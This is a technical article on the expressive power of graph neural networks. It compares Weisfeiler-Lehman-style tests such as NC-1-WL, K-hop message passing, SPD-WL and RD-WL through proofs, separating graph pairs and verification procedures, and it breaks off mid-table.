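*A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines "more powerful" in a way that allows the two tests to be equal. "Strictly more powerful" also requires a separating pair, meaning two graphs that the stronger test distinguishes and the weaker one does not. Two tests are incomparable if neither is at least as strong as the other, and proving that takes two such pairs, one for each direction.

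Many papers describe a network as "not less powerful than 3-WL". This means only that the network separates at least one pair that 3-WL misses. A test that only counts 4-cliques meets that standard, because it separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. But it cannot separate the four-node path from the four-node star, which 1-WL separates in one round, so it is incomparable with both 1-WL and 3-WL. The survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) describes one architecture as more powerful than 1-WL, which is a claim about all pairs, and as "able to distinguish graphs the 2-WL cannot", which requires only one pair.

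### The NC-1-WL test

A test from Liu, Yu and Ji (2022), in *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, is simple enough to go through the whole method. They call it NC-1-WL, where NC stands for "neighbour communication". It adds one item to the 1-WL update, the edges among a node's neighbours:

$$c^{t+1}(v)=\Big(c^{t}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{t}(u):u\in N(v)\}\!\},\ \{\!\{\,\{\!\{c^{t}(u),c^{t}(w)\}\!\}:u,w\in N(v),\ uw\in E\,\}\!\}\Big).$$

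Here $E$ is the set of edges. For each edge between two neighbours $u$ and $w$ of $v$, the test adds one unordered pair, the colours of $u$ and $w$, to the last multiset. Each such edge forms a triangle with $v$, so the size of the last multiset is the number of triangles containing $v$.

Liu and colleagues state two theorems, that NC-1-WL is strictly stronger than 1-WL and that it is strictly weaker than 3-WL. Both are true, but their proof of the second has a gap.

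The test stores one colour per node, as 1-WL does. In a graph with $m$ edges and $T$ triangles, each round reads $2m$ neighbour colours and $3T$ colour pairs, because each corner of a triangle reads the colours of the other two corners as a pair. In a sparse graph with few triangles, this takes little more computation than 1-WL. In a complete graph, $3T$ is about $n^3/2$, so a round takes the same order of computation as a round of 2-FWL.

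### Strictly above 1-WL

When A is NC-1-WL and B is 1-WL, the simulation only needs to discard information. Suppose $f_t$ turns NC-1-WL colours into 1-WL colours after round $t$. Deleting the last multiset from the NC-1-WL colour of $v$ after round $t+1$ and applying $f_t$ to every remaining colour leaves the round-$t$ 1-WL colour of $v$ and the multiset of its neighbours' round-$t$ 1-WL colours. These make up the 1-WL colour of $v$ after round $t+1$. Liu and colleagues also delete the last multiset but omit the induction, which is needed because the remaining entries are still NC-1-WL colours.

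The triangular prism and $K_{3,3}$, which 1-WL confuses, supply strictness. In the prism each node lies in one triangle, so exactly two of its three neighbours are adjacent. In $K_{3,3}$ no two neighbours of a node are adjacent. After one round of NC-1-WL, the nodes have these colours:

| Part of the new colour | Prism, all six nodes | $K_{3,3}$, all six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| own colour | white | white |
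| neighbours | white, white, white | white, white, white |
| edges among neighbours | one pair {white, white} | none |

The colours differ, so NC-1-WL separates the pair in its first round.

### A pair that NC-1-WL misses and 3-WL separates

If a graph has no triangles, the last multiset in the update is empty at every node in every round, so NC-1-WL groups the nodes as 1-WL does. The 1-WL test cannot distinguish the 8-cycle from the two 4-cycles. Neither graph has triangles, so NC-1-WL cannot distinguish them either, but 2-FWL can. Liu and colleagues use another triangle-free pair, adapted from Sato, for the same purpose.

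NC-1-WL often reduces to 1-WL on molecular graphs. In MUTAG, a standard dataset of small molecules, Liu and colleagues count an average of zero edges among a node's neighbours, so the two tests are equivalent there.

NC-1-WL can also fail on graphs with many triangles. It cannot distinguish two graphs of the same size if every node in both has the same degree and lies in the same number of triangles. All nodes start with the same colour and have the same number of neighbours and of pairs of adjacent neighbours, so they keep the same colour in every round. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph meet these conditions, with six neighbours and six triangles at every node.

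### The gap in the published upper bound

It remains to show that 3-WL separates every pair of graphs that NC-1-WL separates. Liu and colleagues begin with two graphs that 3-WL fails to separate. Each starting colour must then occur on the same number of node triples in both graphs. A triple's starting colour records which of its nodes coincide and which are adjacent, so the two graphs contain each kind of triple the same number of times.

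The next step of the proof is to infer from this a one-to-one matching $g$ of the *nodes* such that every triple $(u,v,w)$ has the same starting colour as $(g(u),g(v),g(w))$. Given such a matching, $g$ maps the neighbours of $v$ to the neighbours of $g(v)$ and preserves the edges among them, so NC-1-WL gives $v$ and $g(v)$ the same colour in every round.

But equal counts only give a matching of the *triples*, and the partners of $(u,v,w)$ and $(u,x,y)$ need not begin with the same node. A matching of the nodes that preserves every triple's colour also preserves every edge and non-edge, so it is an isomorphism. If equal counts guaranteed such a matching, 3-WL could identify every graph before its first round.

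The 8-cycle and the two 4-cycles refute it. Each graph has 56 sets of three nodes, of which the same numbers have each possible count of edges:

| Edges among the three nodes | 8-cycle | Two 4-cycles |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0 | 0 |
| two | 8 | 8 |
| one | 32 | 32 |
| none | 16 | 16 |

The starting colours of the triples therefore occur equally often in both graphs, although only one of them is connected. These colours also occur equally often in any two unlabelled, triangle-free graphs with the same degrees, because the degrees fix the number of edges and two-edge paths, and those fix the rest of the table. So the kind of pair that proves strictness in one half of the theorem is a counterexample to the inference in the other half.

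The inference would still fail if the triple colours also had to match in every later round, because they do match for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which are not isomorphic.

### A proof that works

The theorem still holds, by an argument that uses the later rounds. This argument is easier to give for 2-FWL, which has the same power as 3-WL. Huang and Villar write that they know of no explicit proof of that equivalence from the update rules alone.

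Suppose 2-FWL has run on both graphs together until no colour splits any further, and let $\chi(v,u)$ be the final colour of the pair $(v,u)$. Another round would collect the entry $(\chi(v,w),\chi(w,u))$ for every node $w$. Since that round would split nothing, pairs with the same final colour have the same multiset of entries, even if they come from different graphs. They also have the same starting colour ("same", "edge" or "gap"), because later colours include it.

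The final colour of a pair determines the colours of its two nodes. In the multiset for $(v,u)$, only the entry for $w=v$ has a first leg of type "same", and that leg's colour is $\chi(v,v)$. Likewise, the only entry whose second leg is of type "same" gives $\chi(u,u)$. *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (2023) reports a related fact, which it credits to Kiefer, that the groups of nodes found by 2-FWL are finer than those of 1-WL. The theorem needs the same fact with NC-1-WL in place of 1-WL.

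We show by induction that $\chi(v,v)$ determines the NC-1-WL colour $c^t(v)$ for every $t$. This holds at the start because all nodes are white or, if the nodes have labels, because the starting colour of $(v,v)$ includes the label. If the claim holds for round $t$, then $\chi(v,u)$ determines $c^t(v)$ and $c^t(u)$, because it determines $\chi(v,v)$ and $\chi(u,u)$.

The first step is to recover the colours of $v$'s neighbours. The multiset for $(v,v)$ contains an entry $(\chi(v,u),\chi(u,v))$ for every node $u$. The entries whose first component has type "edge" come from the neighbours $u$ of $v$, and each one determines the colour $c^t(u)$.

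For the edges among the neighbours, fix one neighbour $u$. The colour $\chi(v,u)$ determines the multiset of entries $(\chi(v,w),\chi(w,u))$. An entry in which both legs have type "edge" belongs to a common neighbour $w$ of $v$ and $u$, and its first leg gives $c^t(w)$. So $\chi(v,u)$ determines the multiset

$$M(v,u)=\{\!\{\,\{\!\{c^t(u),c^t(w)\}\!\}: w\in N(v)\cap N(u)\,\}\!\}.$$

Combining the multisets $M(v,u)$ for all neighbours $u$ of $v$ counts each edge $uw$ among the neighbours twice, once in $M(v,u)$ with $w$ as the common neighbour and once in $M(v,w)$ with $u$ as the common neighbour, and counts nothing else. Halving the number of times each colour pair occurs therefore gives the last multiset of the NC-1-WL update. In the prism, for example, a node $v$ has two adjacent neighbours and a third that is adjacent to neither. The two adjacent neighbours contribute one pair each and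 the third contributes none, so halving the total gives the single edge in the table above.

The colour $\chi(v,v)$ therefore determines all three parts of $c^{t+1}(v)$, which completes the induction. If 2-FWL gives two graphs the same count of each pair colour, the counts also match for the pairs of type "same", one for each node. Each NC-1-WL colour then occurs equally often in both graphs in every round, so NC-1-WL does not separate them either.

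### A network with the power of NC-1-WL

A simulation can also tie a neural network to a test. The network that Liu and colleagues build, NC-GNN, computes

$$h^{t+1}(v)=\mathrm{MLP}_1\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h^t(v)+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h^t(u)+\sum_{\substack{u,w\in N(v)\\ uw\in E}}\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(h^t(u)+h^t(w)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_1$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_2$ are small ordinary networks and $\epsilon$ is a number that training adjusts. The network cannot separate more than NC-1-WL, for the same reason that message-passing networks cannot separate more than 1-WL. To match the test, it must give different sums to different colour multisets.

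Liu and colleagues show that suitable functions exist by encoding each multiset as a sum whose base-$N$ digits are the colour counts. They give colour number $k$ the value $N^{-k}$, where $N$ is larger than the size of any multiset that can occur. In their example, $N=4$ and the multiset contains colour 0 once and colour 2 twice. The sum is $1+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac98$, which is 1.02 in base four, so the counts can be read from the digits. NC-GNN sums two multisets, putting node colours in the odd places after the point and colour pairs in the even places so that their digits do not overlap. An irrational $\epsilon$ keeps the node's own colour separate from the rest.

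The proof assumes a limit on the size of the multisets and a countable set of possible features.

### NC-1-WL and common-neighbour counts

NC-1-WL and the method of labelling each edge with the number of neighbours its endpoints share both separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$, but neither separates the 8-cycle from two disjoint 4-cycles. They use triangles differently, however, and each separates a pair of graphs that the other does not, so they are incomparable.

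Both pairs use the cuboctahedron. It has a ring of six nodes, a triangle above the ring and a triangle below it. Each corner of the upper triangle is adjacent to both ends of a different ring edge (the first, third or fifth), and the corners of the lower triangle are joined in the same way to the second, fourth and sixth. Each of the twelve nodes has four neighbours and lies in two triangles, and the two ends of every edge have exactly one common neighbour.

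For one direction, the proof uses two copies of the graph. In the first, an extra node (a leaf) is attached to each of the six ring nodes, and in the second, to each of the six triangle corners. In both graphs, every node with a leaf is adjacent to that leaf, two other nodes with leaves and two original nodes without leaves. Every original node without a leaf is adjacent to two nodes with leaves and two without. The endpoints of an edge have no common neighbours if one of them is a leaf, and exactly one otherwise. So 1-WL cannot distinguish the graphs, even when each edge is labelled with its common-neighbour count.

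NC-1-WL separates the two graphs in its second round. Each node with a leaf has two edges between its neighbours. If the leaves are on the ring, both edges join a node with a leaf to a node without one. If the leaves are on the triangles, one edge joins two nodes with leaves and the other joins two nodes without leaves.

For the other direction, consider a twelve-node graph built from three diamonds, where a diamond is two triangles that share an edge. In each diamond, the ends of the shared edge are the middle nodes, a and b, and the other two nodes are the tips. One tip from each diamond forms a triangle with the other two chosen tips, and the three remaining tips form another. The diamonds are also linked in a cycle, with an edge from a in each diamond to b in the next. Again every node has four neighbours and lies in two triangles, so NC-1-WL cannot tell this graph from the plain cuboctahedron.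 But the two middle nodes of a diamond have two common neighbours, and no two adjacent nodes of the cuboctahedron do.

Liu and colleagues argue informally that NC-GNN is "more powerful (or not weaker)" than GraphSNN, a network that weights each edge using the number of nodes and the number of edges in the overlap of its endpoints' neighbourhoods. They reason that two overlaps can have the same counts and still differ in ways that NC-GNN detects, but this supports only "not weaker". 1-WL with both counts on each edge separates the diamond graph from the cuboctahedron, and NC-1-WL does not, so NC-1-WL is not at least as strong as that test.

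A test is at least as strong as GraphSNN if it looks at every pair of common neighbours of two nodes. *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2023) proves this by showing that such a test can simulate GraphSNN. The number of pairs determines the number of nodes in the overlap between the two nodes' neighbourhoods, and the number of adjacent pairs determines the number of edges in that overlap.

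### How strictness claims go wrong

A new feature does not make a test stronger than 1-WL if 1-WL already determines that feature. For example, giving a network each node's degree as an input only saves a round, because the colour determines the degree after one round of 1-WL. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that networks that divide by the degree when they aggregate can match 1-WL, but the test needs one more round. 1-WL also determines the number of walks of a given length from a node, since it can add up the neighbours' counts round by round.

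Comparing two tests before they finish running can make the faster one look stronger. With degrees as starting colours, 1-WL separates the four-node path from the four-node star before its first round, while plain 1-WL needs one round. A comparison after zero rounds would therefore suggest that degrees make the test stronger, but the difference disappears when plain 1-WL runs until it stops. Degrees also don't help with a pair of regular graphs that 1-WL cannot separate, because every node has the same degree.

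Mixing the two conventions for numbering WL tests produces theorems that contradict each other. *A Hierarchy of Graph Neural Networks Based on Learnable Local Features* (2019) cites Fürer for the result that 1-WL cannot count triangles but 2-WL can, which is true only in the numbering of theoretical computer science. For example, 1-WL with the number of 4-cycles at each node is strictly stronger than the machine-learning 2-WL, but it cannot count triangles. It cannot tell the hexagon from two triangles, since neither contains a 4-cycle. Someone who mixed the conventions could wrongly conclude that it counts triangles because it is stronger than "2-WL". The same two graphs can be used to check which convention is in use, because a "2-WL" that separates them is 2-FWL.

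The 2019 paper's theorem states that a class of networks is strictly stronger than 1-WL. To show that the class is at least as strong, the proof uses the fact that it contains ordinary message-passing networks. To show that it is stronger, the proof uses a member of the class that computes the diagonal of $A^3$, whose entry for a node is twice the number of triangles containing that node. The paper says that this member separates two regular graphs with the same degree and size, but that description also fits the 8-cycle and two disjoint 4-cycles, which the diagonal cannot distinguish because neither graph has triangles. Using the prism and $K_{3,3}$ as the example would complete the proof.

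Sometimes the weaker test also separates the proposed pair. To show that their network does more than count triangles, Liu and colleagues describe a node with four neighbours $i,j,p,q$ and two edges among them, which are $ij$ and $ip$ in one case and $ij$ and $pq$ in the other. The node lies in two triangles in both cases. But as five-node graphs, the two cases have degrees 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, so plain 1-WL separates them in one round. If a larger surrounding graph gave all four neighbours the same colour, NC-1-WL would collect two identical colour pairs in both cases and also fail to distinguish them. The conclusion is still correct, as the cuboctahedra with leaves prove. In those graphs, every leaf lies in no triangles and every other node lies in two, and 1-WL with these counts as starting colours does not distinguish the graphs.

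A separating pair can also stop working when the test changes slightly. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2024) uses Fürer pairs, which are two nearly identical graphs built from one base graph. It finds that the usual construction may no longer give a counterexample if some nodes of the base graph carry special marks, so a clique must be added through the marked nodes before building the pair.

### Checking a claimed pair by computer

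A claimed pair of graphs can be checked by running both tests on it. The weaker test must end with equal colour counts for the two graphs, and the stronger test with different counts. *Towards Dynamic Graph Neural Networks with Provably High-Order Expressive Power* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to run a test on the two graphs in parallel and compare their colour multisets in each round. Each node collects colours only from its own graph.

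Equal multisets must produce equal names, so Huang and Villar sort the members and then hash the sorted list into a short code. For NC-1-WL, the program has to sort the two colours inside each pair as well as the list of pairs.

If the hash gives two different lists the same code, the program merges colours and may miss a real difference. Storing the full lists in a dictionary avoids this. If the program uses a separate dictionary for each graph, or does not sort the lists, it may report a difference that does not exist. Comparing a graph with a randomly renumbered copy of itself is a good check for this second kind of error, because no correct test separates the two.

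The program can stop as soon as the counts differ. Otherwise it must continue until a round creates no new colour, which takes at most $n$ rounds for a test on nodes. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) uses such a limit, defining two nodes as indistinguishable if 1-WL gives them the same colour after as many rounds as the larger graph has nodes.

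A correct program should reproduce the following results, where "yes" means that the test separates the pair:

| Pair | 1-WL | NC-1-WL | 1-WL with common-neighbour counts on edges | 3-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prism, $K_{3,3}$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 8-cycle, two 4-cycles | no | no | no | yes |
| cuboctahedron with leaves on the ring, on the triangles | no | yes | no | yes |
| cuboctahedron, diamond graph | no | no | yes | yes |
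| rook's graph, Shrikhande graph | no | no | no | no |

Either answer also has a certificate that people can check without trusting the program. For a "no" from 1-WL, the certificate is a table of the final groups of nodes, like the one for decalin and bicyclopentyl. For a "yes", it can be any quantity that the test's colours determine and that differs between the graphs. Maron and colleagues use the sum of the diagonal of $A^3$, which is six times the number of triangles. This sum is 0 for one graph in their example and 12 for the other, and a network with the power of 3-WL can compute it.

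A program can confirm that one test distinguishes a pair of graphs and another doesn't, but it cannot prove that one test is at least as strong as another. Running NC-1-WL and 3-WL on all pairs of eight-node graphs could turn up a counterexample to the upper bound. If it found none, the bound could still fail on graphs with nine nodes, and only the induction covers every size.

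## What do wider neighbourhoods, distances and spectra add?

NC-1-WL uses only a node's neighbours and the edges among them, so it misses differences that appear only beyond one step, such as the difference between an 8-cycle and two 4-cycles. Other tests use information from further away but still store one colour per node. Some collect colours from nodes several steps away, while others attach a number to each pair of nodes, such as their distance or the number of walks between them. These numbers take less computation than the pair colours of 2-FWL because the test computes them once and never updates them.

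### Collecting colours from several steps away

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful are K-hop Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, study tests in which each node keeps a separate multiset for every number of steps up to a limit $K$:

$$c^{t+1}(v)=\big(c^{t}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{t}(u):u\in Q_1(v)\}\!\},\ \dots,\ \{\!\{c^{t}(u):u\in Q_K(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

Earlier work often confused two definitions of the set $Q_k(v)$. In the shortest-path version, it contains the nodes at distance exactly $k$ from $v$, which we call the $k$-th shell. In the walk version, it contains every node other than $v$ that a walk of exactly $k$ steps from $v$ can reach, so a node may belong to $Q_k(v)$ for several values of $k$. In both versions, $Q_1(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. Using only the multiset for $k=1$ therefore gives 1-WL, so both versions are at least as strong as 1-WL.

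With $K=2$, the shortest-path and walk versions separate different pairs of graphs. Shortest paths separate the hexagon from the two triangles, because a node of the hexagon has two nodes at distance two and a node of a triangle has none. Walks do not separate this pair, because two steps lead to two other nodes in either graph. Walks do separate the triangular prism from $K_{3,3}$, because two steps lead to four other nodes in the prism and only two in $K_{3,3}$. Shortest paths cannot separate these two graphs for any $K$, because every node of either graph has three neighbours, two nodes at distance two and none further away.

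The walk version records which nodes a walk can reach. A network that instead sums the vectors at the ends of all $k$-step walks is no more powerful than 1-WL, which can compute the same total by passing sums along for $k$ rounds. Feng and colleagues use this difference to explain why MixHop cannot distinguish more graphs than 1-WL, even though it reaches several steps in one layer.

For any fixed $K$, the shortest-path version cannot distinguish a ring of $2k$ nodes from two separate rings of $k$ nodes when $k\ge 2K+1$, because every node in both graphs has exactly two nodes at each distance from 1 to $K$. 3-WL can distinguish them.

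Random regular graphs are much easier. Adapting Bollobás's argument about distances, Feng and colleagues prove that one round of the shortest-path version separates almost all pairs of $n$-node graphs in which every node has degree $r$, where $r$ is at least 3 and below $\sqrt{2\log 2n}$. The number of steps needed is about

$$K=\tfrac12\,\frac{\log 2n}{\log (r-1)},$$

which is between five and six for a thousand nodes of degree three. In their simulations with random graphs of degree three and up to 1,280 nodes, $K=2$ already separated almost all pairs. The bound asks for more because it makes a given node of one graph differ from every node of the other, and one such node is enough to separate two graphs.

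The skip-link rings with 41 nodes are a harder test. All nodes of such a ring look alike, so only the shell sizes matter and further rounds add nothing. With $K=2$, the ring with skip 2 has shells of 4 and 4 nodes, the ring with skip 3 has shells of 4 and 6, and the other eight all have 4 and 8. Guessing from these sizes alone would identify the right graph at best 30 per cent of the time on average. For $K=1$, 3 and 4 the figures are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The networks that Feng and colleagues trained on this task scored 12, 32, 62 and 92.7 per cent for $K=1$ to 4, very close to what the shell sizes allow. Raising $K$ further does not help, because the rings with skips 6 and 16 both have shells of 4, 8, 12, 10 and 6 nodes.

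In a sparse graph, the extra computation is modest. If each of 10,000 nodes has four neighbours and the graph branches like a tree within three steps of each node, then each node has 52 others in that range. One round with $K=3$ then takes about 520,000 look-ups, compared with 40,000 for 1-WL and two trillion for 2-FWL.

### Distance colours on decalin and bicyclopentyl

1-WL sorts the ten carbon atoms of either molecule into two junctions, four atoms next to a junction and four outer atoms. Counting the atoms at each distance gives:

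| Atom | Decalin: atoms at distance 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Bicyclopentyl: atoms at distance 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| junction | 3, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| next to a junction | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 0 |
| outer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 |

The two molecules agree up to distance two, so the first round with $K=2$ produces the same three groups as 1-WL. Later rounds never separate the molecules either, because the second shells contain the same colours in both. A junction's second shell has two atoms next to a junction and two outer atoms. The second shell of an atom next to a junction has one atom from each group, and that of an outer atom has one junction and one atom next to a junction.

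With $K=3$, the first round is enough to distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. An atom next to a junction has three atoms at distance three in decalin and two in bicyclopentyl. In both molecules, two of these atoms are in the other ring. Decalin's third is the opposite corner of the atom's own hexagon, and bicyclopentyl has no equivalent because the corners of a pentagon are at most two steps apart.

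The junctions still share a colour after this round, because their rows in the table are identical. In the second round each junction collects its neighbours' new colours, which differ between the molecules, so from then on no atom of decalin has the same colour as any atom of bicyclopentyl. Cutting the bond between the two junctions splits bicyclopentyl in two but leaves decalin connected, and this difference shows in the colours at the bond's ends only from the second round.

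### Edges within a shell

An edge can join two nodes of the same shell. For example, the two atoms farthest from a junction of bicyclopentyl in its own pentagon are both at distance two from it and share a bond. No shell in decalin contains an edge, because such an edge would close an odd cycle and decalin has none. Adding the number of edges in each shell to a node's features separates the two molecules immediately with $K=2$. These counts also separate the skip-link rings that shell sizes do not, since the third shell contains three edges with skip 6 and five with skip 16.

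Feng and colleagues build this into KP-GNN, a framework in which each node also receives a description of the graph formed by each shell. How much this helps to distinguish graphs depends on the description. Counting edges does not distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, because the first shell of every node has six edges in both. KP-GNN also counts distances inside the shell, which separates the two triangles that a node's neighbours form in the rook's graph from the hexagon they form in the Shrikhande graph.

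KP-GNN is therefore not bounded by 3-WL. On the 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes, KP-GNN with $K=1$ identified every graph, while a plain $K$-hop network identified one in fifteen, no better than guessing. KP-GNN is not stronger than 3-WL either, because with a fixed $K$ it cannot distinguish rings of $k$ nodes from rings of $2k$ nodes when $k\ge 2K+2$. The shells in these rings always have two nodes and contain no edges.

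3-WL can recover any statistic about pairs of nodes around $v$, but not every statistic about triples. Let $\chi$ be the final colours of 2-FWL. The colour $\chi(v,u)$ determines the distance from $v$ to $u$, as the walk counts below will show. It also determines the multiset of entries $(\chi(v,w),\chi(w,u))$, which gives, for every further node $w$, its distance from $v$ and whether it is adjacent to $u$. This is enough to recover the statistics about pairs, including the number of edges in each shell, which follows by the same halving step as for NC-1-WL. For triples, consider three neighbours of $v$ that are all adjacent to one another, and so form a 4-clique with $v$. The rook's graph contains 4-cliques and the Shrikhande graph does not, yet 3-WL cannot distinguish the two graphs.

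*N-WL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Neighbourhood WL hierarchy, which makes the size of these sets explicit. The hierarchy has two parameters, the radius $d$ of the neighbourhood around each node and the number $t$ of nodes in it that the test examines together. By the argument above, the tests with $t=1$ or $t=2$ are bounded by 3-WL at every radius. The test with $t=3$ and $d=1$ is not, because it finds two triangles among the neighbours of a node in the rook's graph and none in the Shrikhande graph.

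Wang and colleagues also prove that a test loses no power if it examines only connected induced subgraphs, meaning sets of nodes linked through the edges among them. For $t=2$, the colours of all nodes in the neighbourhood determine the multiset of all colour pairs. Removing the pairs from adjacent nodes leaves the pairs from non-adjacent nodes, so recording the non-adjacent pairs as well adds no information. NC-1-WL can therefore ignore pairs of neighbours that are not adjacent to each other. This saves a lot of work in a sparse graph, because most sets of nodes are not connected.

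Papp and Wattenhofer define the strongest version of this approach, where each node starts with the complete structure of the graph within $k$ steps of it, up to isomorphism. With $k=1$, this separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. It doesn't separate the 8-cycle from the two 4-cycles, because every node in these graphs forms a path of three nodes with its neighbours. Preprocessing requires solving many small isomorphism problems, so they treat this version mainly as a theoretical tool.

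### Shortest paths and electrical resistance

If $K$ has no limit, every node collects from the whole graph. *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* calls this the Generalised Distance WL test and allows any distance $d$:

$$c^{t+1}(v)=\{\!\{\,(d(v,u),\,c^{t}(u)) : u\in V\,\}\!\}.$$

SPD-WL uses the shortest-path distance, which is infinite for nodes that no path connects. The entries with distances 0 and 1 give a node's own colour and its neighbours' colours, so SPD-WL is at least as strong as 1-WL. It is strictly stronger because it separates the 8-cycle from two 4-cycles. It does not separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$, but NC-1-WL does, so SPD-WL and NC-1-WL are incomparable.

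SPD-WL can no longer distinguish the 8-cycle from the two 4-cycles if we add a hub to each graph and connect it to all eight nodes. In both graphs, every old node then has three neighbours and five nodes at distance two, and the hub has eight neighbours, so SPD-WL colours the two graphs identically in every round. Removing the hub leaves the 8-cycle connected but separates the two 4-cycles. A node whose removal disconnects part of the graph is a cut node, and an edge with the same property is a cut edge.

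RD-WL uses the resistance distance $R(u,v)$, which is the resistance measured between $u$ and $v$ when every edge is a one-ohm resistor. Extra routes lower the resistance even when they are not shortest paths. In the example, the resistance between the hub and any other node is $47/105$ ohm with the 8-cycle and $49/105$ ohm with the 4-cycles, so RD-WL separates the graphs in its first round. It also separates the prism from $K_{3,3}$, because neighbours in $K_{3,3}$ are $5/9$ ohm apart, while those in the prism are $8/15$ ohm apart along a triangle and $3/5$ ohm apart between the triangles.

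RD-WL always detects cut nodes. Let $u$ be a cut node of a connected graph, and let $x$ be a node with the same final colour as $u$, in that graph or another connected one. Let $z$ be a node at the maximum resistance $M$ from $u$, and let $w$ be a node at resistance $r$ from $u$ that would be disconnected from $z$ if $u$ were removed. All current from $w$ to $z$ passes through $u$, so $R(w,z)=r+M$.

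Since $x$ has the colour of $u$, some node $w'$ with the colour of $w$ lies at resistance $r$ from $x$, and no node lies further than $M$ from $x$. Since $w'$ has the colour of $w$, some node $z'$ lies at resistance $r+M$ from $w'$. The triangle inequality now gives

$$r+M=R(w',z')\le R(w',x)+R(x,z')\le r+M,$$

so both inequalities are equalities. Two resistances add up exactly only when every route from $w'$ to $z'$ goes through $x$, so $x$ is a cut node too.

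With shortest paths, every step except the last still holds. Equality then shows only that $x$ lies on a shortest path from $w'$ to $z'$, and another path between them may avoid $x$.

A test that uses both shortest-path and resistance distances can easily recognise a cut edge, because its endpoints are neighbours with a resistance of exactly one ohm between them. Any other route between them would lower the resistance. The resistance between the two junction atoms is one ohm in bicyclopentyl and $5/7$ ohm in decalin, where two five-bond routes run parallel to the bond that joins them.

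More surprisingly, SPD-WL detects every cut edge without using resistances. *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* proves this by considering two cases, depending on whether the edge's ends share a colour. In each case, it builds an auxiliary graph of how the nodes of those colours connect. SPD-WL's final colour counts also determine the tree obtained by shrinking each part without cut edges to a point, and RD-WL's determine the corresponding tree for cut nodes.

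Resistance distance alone does not determine whether two nodes are neighbours. Two nodes on the same side of $K_{3,3}$ are not adjacent but are only $2/3$ ohm apart, while neighbours in a tree are 1 ohm apart. The simple proof that SPD-WL contains 1-WL therefore does not carry over when resistance replaces shortest-path distance. Using both distances avoids this problem.

Each round of either test takes $n^2$ look-ups, or about a tenth of a second for the graph with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. Finding all shortest paths takes about $nm$ steps, or $2\times10^8$ here, and finding all resistances takes about $n^3$, or $10^{12}$. Either test stores only $n$ colours, but the program also has to store a table of $n^2$ distances unless it recomputes them.

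### Why 3-WL still bounds these tests

The final colours of 2-FWL determine the number of walks of every length between two nodes. A walk of $k+1$ steps from $u$ to $v$ is a walk of $k$ steps from $u$ to some neighbour $w$ of $v$, followed by the edge $wv$. If $W_k(u,v)$ is the number of walks with $k$ steps, then

$$W_{k+1}(u,v)=\sum_{w\in N(v)}W_k(u,w).$$

Suppose the colour of each pair $(u,v)$ determines $W_k(u,v)$. The next round collects the colours $(\chi(u,w),\chi(w,v))$ for every vertex $w$. The second colour determines whether $w$ is a neighbour of $v$, and the first determines $W_k(u,w)$. Summing $W_k(u,w)$ over the neighbours $w$ of $v$ gives $W_{k+1}(u,v)$, so the new colour of $(u,v)$ determines $W_{k+1}(u,v)$.

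The distance between two nodes is the smallest $k$ with $W_k>0$, so the pair colour determines it as well. Each round can double the longest distance that the colours determine, because a midpoint $w$ splits a shortest path into two halves. Dorfman, Herold and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers if We've Seen the Graph*, report that about $\log n$ rounds of 2-FWL are enough to determine all distances in weighted graphs too.

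The argument for resistance needs one more step. The expected time for a random walker to go from $u$ to $v$ and back is $2m\,R(u,v)$. This time is a sum over the walks that stop when they first reach their target, each weighted by its length and by the degrees of the vertices along it. A similar induction shows that 2-FWL also determines these walks and degrees.

The colour $\chi(v,v)$ therefore determines both distances from $v$ to each node $u$, together with the colour $\chi(u,u)$. Each round of SPD-WL or RD-WL uses only this information, so the simulation used for NC-1-WL also works here. It also covers both versions of $K$-hop message passing, for which Feng and colleagues give a different proof.

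Distance-regular graphs, which include connected strongly regular graphs, are the hardest case for tests of this kind. In these graphs, the number of nodes at distance $i$ from $u$ and $j$ from $v$ depends only on $i$, $j$ and the distance between $u$ and $v$. *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* proves that SPD-WL separates two connected distance-regular graphs exactly when their shell sizes (the number of nodes at each distance from a given node) differ. RD-WL and 2-FWL both separate them exactly when their intersection arrays differ. An intersection array lists, for two nodes at each distance, how many neighbours of one are a step closer to the other and how many are a step further away. RD-WL therefore matches 2-FWL on this class while storing only one colour per node.

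The dodecahedron and the Desargues graph, which both have 20 nodes of degree three, illustrate the difference. In both graphs, every node has 3, 6, 6, 3 and 1 nodes at distances one to five, so SPD-WL cannot distinguish them. But when two nodes are at distance two, the second has one neighbour further from the first in the dodecahedron and two in the Desargues graph, so RD-WL and 2-FWL separate the graphs. The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph have the same intersection array, and none of these tests can distinguish them.

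### Walks, traces and eigenvalues

Balcilar and colleagues draw on a result of Geerts that describes 1-WL and 3-WL through matrix formulas. Each formula starts with the adjacency matrix $A$ and applies only certain operations, in any order, until a single number remains. For example, $\mathbf 1^{\top}A^2\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the column of ones, gives the sum of the squared degrees. Two graphs count as different if some formula gives them different numbers.

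| Operations allowed | Power |
|---|---|
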